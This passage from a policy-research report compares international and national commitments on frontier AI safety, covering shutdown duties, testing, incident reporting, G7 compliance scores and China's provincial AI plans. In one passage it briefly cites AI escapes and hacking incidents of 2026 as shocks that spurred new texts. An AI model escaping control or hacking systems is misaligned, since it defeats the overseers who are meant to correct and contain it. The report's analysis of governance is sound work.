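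No international text in the table is specific about incident reporting. In 2023 the G7 put the word "incidents" in the heading of an action but did not define an incident or set a deadline. Three years later the Paris signatories only recognised the value of agreeing on a classification. The laws of the EU, California and New York set exact deadlines.

Only the White House, Hiroshima and Seoul company texts include protection of model weights. Its absence from the Paris Call is odd, because five of the nine companies that signed the Call (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) had already promised it in Seoul. The signatories' wish to preserve "the benefits of open-weight development", meaning the release of models that anyone can download, does not explain the omission, because a company can publish one model's weights and still guard those of another.

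### What only companies promised

The duty to stop appears in specific form only once, in the commitments companies made in Seoul. A day later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risk but did not say that a developer would have to stop at one. No group of governments has yet endorsed that duty in a joint text, although the EU has since written a version of it into its rules.

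Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt dangerous models but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

Companies are also the only parties that promised to protect model weights, since the G7 governments just called on developers to do it. Nine of the table's eleven specific entries are in the White House, Hiroshima and Seoul company texts, partly because all six rows describe things that developers do. Still, a government could promise to require any of the six by law, and none did so in specific terms in these texts.

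### Signatures against strength

Larger groups of governments have mostly produced weaker texts. Across thirteen government texts, the rank correlation between the number of states and the highest score is about −0.56, where −1 would mean that texts with more states always scored lower and 0 would mean no relationship. This set adds the G20 principles, the ASEAN guide, the two UN resolutions, the Seoul leaders' declaration and the Call for Control of September 2026 to the comparison, and counts the OECD once.

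That figure describes these cases but cannot establish a rule, because there are so few texts and several come from the same series of summits. A small group also does not guarantee a strong text, since ten leaders in Seoul and ten ASEAN governments each produced one that scores only 2. The American resolution at the UN had 123 sponsors and scores 3, the same as the Bletchley Declaration with 28 signatories.

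### The tipping point

A third of the UN's 193 members is 64.3, so the 65th state takes a text past Finnemore and Sikkink's mark.

The OECD Recommendation has 48 states, or 25 percent of states, and its growth is not speeding up. Of the six states it has gained since 2019, four had joined by July 2021, according to White & Case's *AI Watch*. The 2025 Paris statement reached 30 percent, with 58 states. The New Delhi declaration has 90 states, or 47 percent. The copy from the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists only 87, which is still well past a third. Both UN resolutions also pass a third if sponsors count as adopters.

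The texts that pass are a declaration that scores 0 and two resolutions that encourage governments to act but don't check whether they do. The one-third figure comes from cases in which a state had to let women vote or give up land mines, whereas endorsing the New Delhi declaration did not require a state to do anything about dangerous models. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in the explanations states give when they break it, but the declaration contains no safety promise for a state to break, so no state will have to give such an explanation.

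A better count of support for AI safety norms leaves out texts that name no severe risk. Twenty-eight states signed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined later. The Seoul ministerial statement adds only Mexico, and the Paris Call adds Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone. In total, 34 states, or 18 percent of the UN's members, have signed at least one of the three. Adding everyone who signed September's Call for Control would bring the total to 45 at most. By this measure, the norm is some way short of a tipping point and has gained few states since 2023.

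### Depth and participation

Political scientists have met this problem in treaties. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states usually keep their treaties without enforcement because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They were answering scholars who had concluded from this compliance that enforcement matters little. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating while the others comply, so a deep agreement needs a credible threat of punishment, and states settle for a shallow one where nobody can punish violations.

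AI soft law carries almost no punishment, and no soft-law clause in these cases scores above 5 out of 7. The duty to have a safety framework reached 7 only after legislators attached fines to it.

A commitment with a high score can still be shallow, because the score rates wording and depth depends on what the signatory was already doing. The Seoul promise to publish a framework was shallow for Anthropic, which already had one, and deep for Mistral AI, which had published none by December 2025. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, in which those who need to change least comply most.

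The idea that a wide agreement has to be shallow is more disputed. Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) uses a bargaining model to show that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can take on different obligations, a reluctant state can join without weakening the others' commitments. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested the trade-off on more than 200 environmental treaties in *Is There a "Depth Versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* They found that it was less severe than the theory implies and that offers of assistance encouraged states to join.

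Both points apply to AI. Few countries host a frontier developer, so an agreement could call for those countries to require tests and for the rest to do something else, such as report incidents. The summit declarations instead contained the same commitments for every government. The American resolution came closer to the pattern that Bernauer and colleagues describe because it encouraged testing and promised help to developing countries, though it attached no money to that promise. It has the best score of any text with more than 65 backers.

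### Empty promises

A government may also accept a demanding text and ignore it. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2005) compares governments' ratification of human-rights treaties with their records of repression from 1976 to 1999. Ratification often failed to improve a government's conduct and sometimes coincided with worse conduct. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that governments could ratify the treaties for show because nobody enforced them. What they call the paradox of empty promises is that the treaties still helped make human rights a legitimate demand, and governments in countries with closer ties to international campaign groups tended to behave better.

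The Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds is a better example of an empty promise on safety than the New Delhi declaration, which contains no substantive safety commitment for governments to neglect. Within nine months of the Seoul plan, 21 of the 27 governments behind it had signed the Paris statement, which does not mention thresholds.

The hopeful part of the paradox may be harder to repeat with AI. Prisoners and their families can tell a campaign group about torture, but a failed safety test inside a company may leave no victim or outside witness. Independent evaluation and incident reporting could expose such a failure, but they have returned only in general terms.

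### Did bargaining weaken the texts?

The surviving drafts give little support to the explanation that the texts are weak because negotiators traded safety clauses for signatures. On 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders gathered in New Delhi, EU officials received a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its passage on secure and trusted AI is identical to the one in the final declaration, and later changes elsewhere were limited to grammar and the list of names. India's extra day at the end therefore brought in more signatures without the loss of any safety clause.

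Negotiators seem to have settled the Paris statement early too. Three days before the summit, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) presented it as the text "to be adopted", with only a minor update to the title. Any hard bargaining must have happened before then, in unpublished drafts.

A change of membership does not explain the loss either, since at least 26 of the 28 states at Bletchley endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Those governments had already accepted a warning of catastrophic harm and could presumably have accepted one again. The newcomers might have refused, but no public record shows that anyone asked them.

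The host's choice of subject explains more. When France chose safety as the subject in 2026, shutdown and severe risks came back. But hosts consider who will sign when they choose a subject. A host that expects objections to a clause can leave it out of the first draft, so the prospect of bargaining can shape the text even when no bargaining takes place. The drafts don't show whether a host had no interest in thresholds or thought they had no chance of being agreed.

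### Did strong content move to smaller forums?

Safety commitments may also have moved to agreements among fewer states more than they weakened. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a group that starts with the states most willing to cooperate, and admits others later, can reach a deeper agreement than one that includes everyone from the start. The Paris Call looks like an attempt at this, since nine states accepted it and it is open to others.

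The table supports this explanation for shutdown, evaluation and incident reporting, which all reappeared in the smaller Paris group, but not for model weights and the duty to stop, which that group left out. Those two went into law instead, most fully in the EU. Zhang and colleagues explain that under the EU's Code of Practice, at least one of a developer's risk tiers must describe abilities that no current model has. Developers also estimate when they might build a model that exceeds the highest tier, so that the authorities can prepare. This goes further than the Seoul commitments, which did not include predicting when a company would reach a threshold.

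A small group of states adopted some of the strong safety commitments, and a few legislatures adopted others. But those legislatures can bind only developers that do business in their jurisdictions, and states outside those jurisdictions have gained no promise from anyone.

### Silence in a text and silence in policy

An "absent" entry means only that the signatories did not include the commitment in that text; they may still have a policy on the subject. For example, Britain's institute continued to test frontier models after the government endorsed a New Delhi declaration that did not cover such tests.

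On testing, at least, China requires more of AI developers at home than most signatories of these international texts do. Its government signed the Paris and New Delhi texts, which don't mention testing, and its own 2024 UN resolution didn't call for it. But since August 2023, as Zhang and colleagues describe, Chinese rules have required providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. In 2025 the government added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and added preventing loss of control to the principles in its official guidance.

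The assessments mainly check a model's content. A provider has to show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. A developer could pass without finding out whether its model helps people make a biological weapon. China's law would fill the table's row on testing before release, but much of that testing is for a different kind of harm.

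## What predicts uptake

China requires safety tests at home that its international texts do not mention, while Britain hosted the first summit on frontier AI and passed no law on frontier models. The factors that lead a government to sign a text may therefore predict poorly which rules it will adopt at home, and even less well what developers will do. Each predictor has to be tested separately against signing, domestic rules and what developers do.

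The quantitative evidence comes from comparisons of national AI strategies, scores for how well G7 and G20 governments keep their promises, and a study of how China's national AI plan spread to its provinces. All of it covers AI policy in general more than safety.

### What national strategies have in common

The largest comparison is by Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched 205 states and found 95 with a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. They read 74 strategies in English, counting updated versions separately, and recorded the goals, methods and principles in each.

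| Element | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies encouraged public consultation or focused on legislation. Governments agree most on things that don't burden their companies, and "ethical use" commits them to very little. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts the language without the substance. They did not code for safety frameworks, leaving that to future research, so their figures cannot show whether commitments such as testing before release have spread.

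Their totals allow a rough test of Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point. Forty-nine countries had a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, or about twelve new countries a year at first and nine or ten a year afterwards. Adoption had reached the tipping point of about a third of the 205 states almost exactly by the end of 2022, but did not speed up afterwards. The earlier totals may use a slightly different definition of a strategy, but only a large error in them could hide a cascade.

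Other studies describe the strategies without explaining how they spread. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) compares 25 countries on eight subjects, including regulation, public investment and workforce skills. Nearly all put innovation first. A minority wanted to lead in setting technical standards, but most deferred to existing international ones. That deference might help a safety standard spread if governments agreed on one.

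A London School of Economics study, described in Spill's *How Countries Write Their AI Futures*, scored 56 strategies on eight themes and grouped similar countries. It placed the United States in a growth-oriented group based on the 2025 AI Action Plan, but the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it in a different group. A country's position thus depends partly on which document the researcher picks, which is a problem for any study that treats one text as a government's policy.

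Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, used network analysis on 15 to 20 strategies to see whether each government's goals matched its own policy tools. They did not trace influence between countries.

### What the G7 compliance scores measure

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has published yearly reports since 1996 on how well G7 members keep selected summit promises. A member gets 100 percent for full compliance, 50 percent for partial, and nothing for inaction or doing the opposite. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025), also from the group, gives an average of 92 percent for AI commitments, compared with 78 percent for all subjects since the summits began. Kirton concludes that governments carry out their leaders' joint promises at home.

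That average covers only four of the 32 AI commitments leaders made from 2018 to 2023. The table lists those four and three more that the group has scored since.

| Summit | What members promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Retrain workers for new jobs | 75% |
| 2019 | Keep exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| 2021 | Rally partners around a human-centric approach to AI | 94% |
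| 2023 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |
| 2024 | Make AI foster equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| 2025 | Sustain investment in AI programmes for small firms | 88% |
| 2025 | Use AI to help build secure energy systems | 88% |

None of the seven is a safety-relevant commitment, so a government could score 100 percent on all of them without asking a developer to test anything.

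Other averages for G7 compliance differ because they cover different commitments. Nancy Scott, in *G7 France*, reports 74 percent for 22 commitments on digital technology as a whole. In June 2026 Kirton, in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, gave the same figure for AI and quantum computing, and 91 percent for the commitments of the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The 91 percent matches the average score in van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (2026) for six digital commitments, only two of which are mainly about AI.

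The scoring rules are also generous. For the 2024 promise, the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave full marks for four "strong" actions, such as funding research on how AI will change work, even if the government would have taken them anyway. Several weak actions, such as attending meetings, could earn half marks.

At the G20's 2023 summit, leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members, including China and Russia, a score of 100 percent for compliance with this promise. The evidence for Argentina included a seminar on web accessibility, the UN resolution of March 2024, and its joining the Hiroshima Friends Group. Signing one soft-law text therefore counted as complying with another,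 so the score could not distinguish governments that only signed texts from those that acted on them.

### How China's plan reached its provinces

China offers a cleaner test because its central government issued a single plan to many provincial governments. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) traces the State Council's 2017 AI plan through 580 provincial policy documents. By May 2023, 24 of 31 provinces had issued long-term plans that cited the State Council's plan.

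The study used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small numbers of cases. It scores each province from 0 to 1 on every condition, such as the strength of its universities, and then identifies combinations of conditions that regularly occur with the outcome. This suits soft law better than testing each predictor alone, because a cause may have an effect only when combined with another.

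Khanal and colleagues tested four conditions: the strength of local AI companies, the strength of universities and research institutes, income per person, and the province's political weight in Beijing. No single condition was necessary. Provinces adopted a plan if they had strong universities, or if they had both strong companies and political weight. Income made no difference to adoption, but high income was part of both combinations that led to a large number of further AI policies.

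Speed was a poor sign of commitment. Guizhou, one of the poorest provinces, had a plan within 70 days, while Beijing, the richest and the country's leading AI centre, took 2,123. Khanal and colleagues suggest that some provinces "copy and paste" the central text to show loyalty, and that stronger ones take longer because they adapt it. Their formal result, which links fast adoption to political weight, strong companies and weaker universities, is less convincing because Anhui, one of its four examples, was slower than 17 of the 24 adopters.

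The provinces also changed the content. The national plan mentions international or technological competition 14 times and national security eight times, while all the provincial plans combined mention competition 11 times and security four times. Local officials were more interested in growth, and their targets for the core AI industry in 2020 added up to almost three times the national target. If provinces rework a plan from a government that can promote or dismiss their leaders, sovereign states are unlikely to copy a voluntary text whole.

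Guangxi fits none of the combinations. It is poor and has weak companies and universities, but it acted quickly, issued 20 AI policies and used every type of policy tool in the study. Its leaders were enthusiastic about digital technology and wanted to use AI to build ties with ASEAN. Committed leaders can apparently make up for many of these weaknesses.

### Nine predictors at three levels

The table shows how well these studies and the cases support each predictor. "Supported" means that several cases fit the predictor and few contradict it. "Plausible" means that the predictor has a sensible mechanism and some evidence, but has not been well tested.

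| Predictor | Signing | National rules | Company conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of the sponsoring club | Supported | Fails | No test |
| A host that invests in the text | Supported | Fails | Plausible for reporting |
| Precise wording | Fails | Plausible | Plausible |
| Low cost to companies | Supported | Plausible | Plausible |
| A reporting mechanism | Plausible deterrent | No test | Plausible for disclosure |
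| Fit with existing national rules | Supported | Supported | No test |
| State capacity | Fails | Plausible | Plausible |
| Support from the United States and China | Fails | Fails | Plausible |
| Shocks | Supported for timing | Plausible | Plausible |

### Clubs and hosts

Members of an international group can be expected to sign its texts, because they helped write them and want to stay in good standing, and they generally do. OECD members made up 36 of the first 42 adherents to the OECD's Recommendation, and the Hiroshima Friends Group started with 49 countries and regions, mostly OECD members. The pattern is partly true by definition, since OECD members adopted the Recommendation together instead of making 36 separate decisions.

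Membership in an international group is a poor predictor of domestic AI law. Every G7 government backed the Hiroshima code, but the EU has a binding law, Japan's law has no direct penalties and the United States has no federal statute on frontier models. South Korea, which is not in the G7, went further than Japan. Vietnam has binding duties although the ASEAN guide is voluntary.

Regional groups vary in a similar way. Faveri and Bhasin found that African national strategies were very close to the African Union's, while Nordic and Baltic countries shared a few values but differed on methods. EU members' strategies were close to the European Commission's on regulation and economic aims, but many of them predate the 2025 Commission document used for the comparison, so they cannot have been copied from it.

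A host that cares about a subject should get more governments to agree to more text. Kirton's counts strongly support this. G7 leaders made 104 AI commitments at their summits from 2018 to 2025, and 71 came from the two summits Canada hosted. Italy's 2024 summit added 25.

A host's interests can change. Canada hosted the G7 in both 2018 and 2025, and Donald Trump was the American president both times. Kirton classifies 21 of the 24 commitments from 2018 as dealing with risk, although only three of them mention safety by name. For 2025, the figure is eight of 47. France moved in the opposite direction, giving risk more attention in the Paris Call of 2026 than in its 2025 statement.

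Hosting does not reliably lead to legislation, as Britain's case shows, and sponsors do not necessarily keep promises better than others. Japan has promoted AI principles for longer than any other G7 member, but it scored 71 percent on the digital commitments in Scott's article, compared with Britain's 90, and came last on the Kananaskis promises overall. The scorers work from public information and may miss some Japanese policies. Hosts do seem able to persuade domestic companies to take part, as Japan and France did with the Hiroshima reports.

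### Precision, cost and reporting

Finnemore and Sikkink expected clear norms to spread further than vague ones, but the vaguer safety texts have usually had more signatories.

Precise wording may help uptake later on. A legislator can turn "publish a framework" into law more easily than "promote trustworthy AI", and outsiders could check which companies had published one after Seoul. In the Kananaskis scores, though, the vaguest promises scored highest. Members got 100 percent for being "determined to enhance border management" and for continuing to work on infrastructure, but 31 percent for a roadmap that had to set minimum criteria for trade in critical minerals. The scores don't show whether governments keep precise promises less often or observers notice more easily when they break them.

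There is better evidence that norms spread when they require little of companies. Almost every national strategy funds research, and few concentrate on legislation. ASEAN governments preferred Singapore's manual to the EU's binding model, and developers in Paris accepted outside testing only "where appropriate". The first companies to sign the White House commitments also seem to have been those whose business the promises already suited.

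The cost to a country's own companies seems to shape what a law contains more than which government passes it. If cost determined which governments regulate, those without frontier developers should have been first. But in Schwab and colleagues' survey of twenty of these jurisdictions, only the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. California, where several leading developers are based, passed a law on them, but it mostly required what those companies were already doing. The governor had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before.

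A reporting mechanism should improve conduct by exposing broken promises, but the risk of exposure might also discourage governments from signing. China and Russia accepted the OECD's principles only in the G20's version, which the OECD does not monitor, though they may have had other reasons to avoid an OECD instrument.

The companies that join the Hiroshima framework are mainly volunteers. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part in its first trial, according to IEU Monitoring (2024), but many that later pledged to report have not done so. The framework has produced documents, but its effect on how companies handle dangerous models is unknown because nobody has compared companies that report with similar ones that do not, before and after reporting began.

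### Existing rules and state capacity

Governments find it easier to accept a text that resembles what they already do. While the G7 was working on its guiding principles in 2023, a Canadian official described to a parliamentary committee how members would bring them into domestic policy through measures they had already adopted or were preparing. The EU would use its AI Act, Canada its AI bill, and the United States the White House commitments and a forthcoming executive order, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

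Rules that fit the G7 text when it was signed did not always last. Of the legal instruments the official named, only the EU's survived, more because of domestic politics than because of the text's wording.

Harrison (2024), in *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics*, compared EU and American AI ethics policy documents from 2018 to 2023, using process tracing to look for the steps by which one side might have influenced the other. The American approach moved substantially towards the EU's, especially on "trustworthy AI", although the United States did not pass a binding law. Harrison attributes this shift to emulation and competition. However, the study looks for influence in one direction, and both sides also worked on the OECD principles, which could have brought them closer without either copying the other.

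Low state capacity encourages governments to copy AI norms but makes the norms harder to apply. A government with few experts gains a lot by copying, which Faveri and Bhasin suggest is why African strategies follow the continental one so closely. Khanal and colleagues give a similar explanation for the provinces that adopted China's plan quickly. But putting a text into practice takes staff, money and technical skill. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, gathered AI principles from 29 countries but found tools for applying them, such as laws, standards, checklists and software, in only 14. They chose their documents by hand, so the gap is indicative at best.

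Wealth is a rough indicator of a country's capacity to adopt AI safety norms. World Bank researchers found that rich countries dominate an index of readiness for AI, but some poorer ones score higher than expected for their wealth. Safety also requires quite specific expertise. A ministry may run excellent digital services but have nobody who can test whether a model helps with biological weapons.

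### The United States, China and shocks

A text's subject and invitation list explain its number of signatories better than American or Chinese support does. The New Delhi text had 90 signatories, including both countries, but Bletchley also included both and had only 28. The Paris text drew 58 without the United States, and the Seoul ministerial text drew 27 without China.

Great powers have not controlled national policy. GIGA, a German research institute, calls the 2025 Paris summit a turning point because American officials openly challenged the EU's preferred model of governance. The EU still kept the duties it places on developers of frontier models. Faveri and Bhasin name Canada, Finland and China, of which only China is a great power, as the early movers whose language later strategies adopted.

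Both countries should have their greatest effect on conduct, because they host most frontier developers and can compel them. The evidence so far is one-sided. The American export order of June 2026 changed what American companies may release, but it did not come from an international text.

Shocks are the best predictor of when governments write new texts. The White House commitments, the Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration and the political deal on the AI Act all came within about thirteen months of ChatGPT's release. The Call for Control, the Security Council meeting and the Paris Call came within a few months of the escapes and hacking incidents of 2026.

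According to Kirton's figures, G7 leaders made 24 AI commitments in 2018 without any shock comparable to ChatGPT's release. This casts doubt on Rapson's claim in *The G7's Response to AI Governance* (2024) that the issue "seemingly emerged overnight" and first had a prominent place on the G7's agenda in 2023. Governments also adopted national AI strategies at about the same rate in the three years after ChatGPT's release as in the two years before. The release seems to have changed what governments discussed, especially about frontier models, more than how many had an AI policy.

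A shock does not guarantee agreement. Kirton writes that two events "shocked" G7 leaders before their 2026 summit in Evian: Anthropic's Mythos model, which revealed how vulnerable their computer systems were, and the American order that cut off foreign access to the newest models. The leaders gave AI executives their own session at the summit, but only four G7 countries were among the first signatories of the Paris Call that November.

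### Why causes are hard to establish

Many of these predictors occur together. The New Delhi declaration was vaguely worded, required little of its signatories, had a host looking for investment, and was supported by both the United States and China, so we can't tell from its 90 signatures which of these mattered. With nine predictors and thirteen government texts, a researcher could find some combination that fits every case but might well fail to predict the outcome of the next summit.

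Common causes make it harder to tell whether one government's rules influenced another's. ChatGPT reached every government in the same few weeks, so two countries that wrote similar rules in 2023 may both have been reacting to it. The G7, the OECD and the summits are not independent cases either, because the same officials sit in several of them.

The hardest problem is that governments and companies tend to promise what they already do. At Kananaskis, leaders agreed to "sustain" investment in AI programmes for small firms, so a member could comply by keeping its budget unchanged. Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks before they promised in Seoul to publish them. High compliance in such cases is evidence that the signatories chose their promises carefully, and compliance would be just as high if the promises had no effect.

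The usual way to find out what predicts uptake is an event-history study, which follows each government year by year and estimates how its chance of adopting a rule changes when, for example, a neighbour adopts it or a crisis occurs. There appears to be no such study of AI safety rules. *The politics of AI governance*, a project at Cambridge's Bennett School, is studying how AI policies spread and why only some governments move from broad principles to concrete commitments, but it has not yet reported results. An event-history study of binding duties on frontier developers would have only four adopters to analyse: the EU, South Korea and two American states.

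Smaller comparisons can rule out some explanations. Canada and France each hosted twice and produced very different texts the second time, so a fixed national culture cannot explain the difference. For companies, researchers could record each developer's practices before it signs, then compare its later practices with those of a similar developer that did not sign. The study of the White House commitments had no record of practices before signing.

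Drafting records, where they exist, are more useful than counts. They exist for the AI Act's definition of AI, but governments have published nothing comparable for norms on testing, shutdown or incident reporting.
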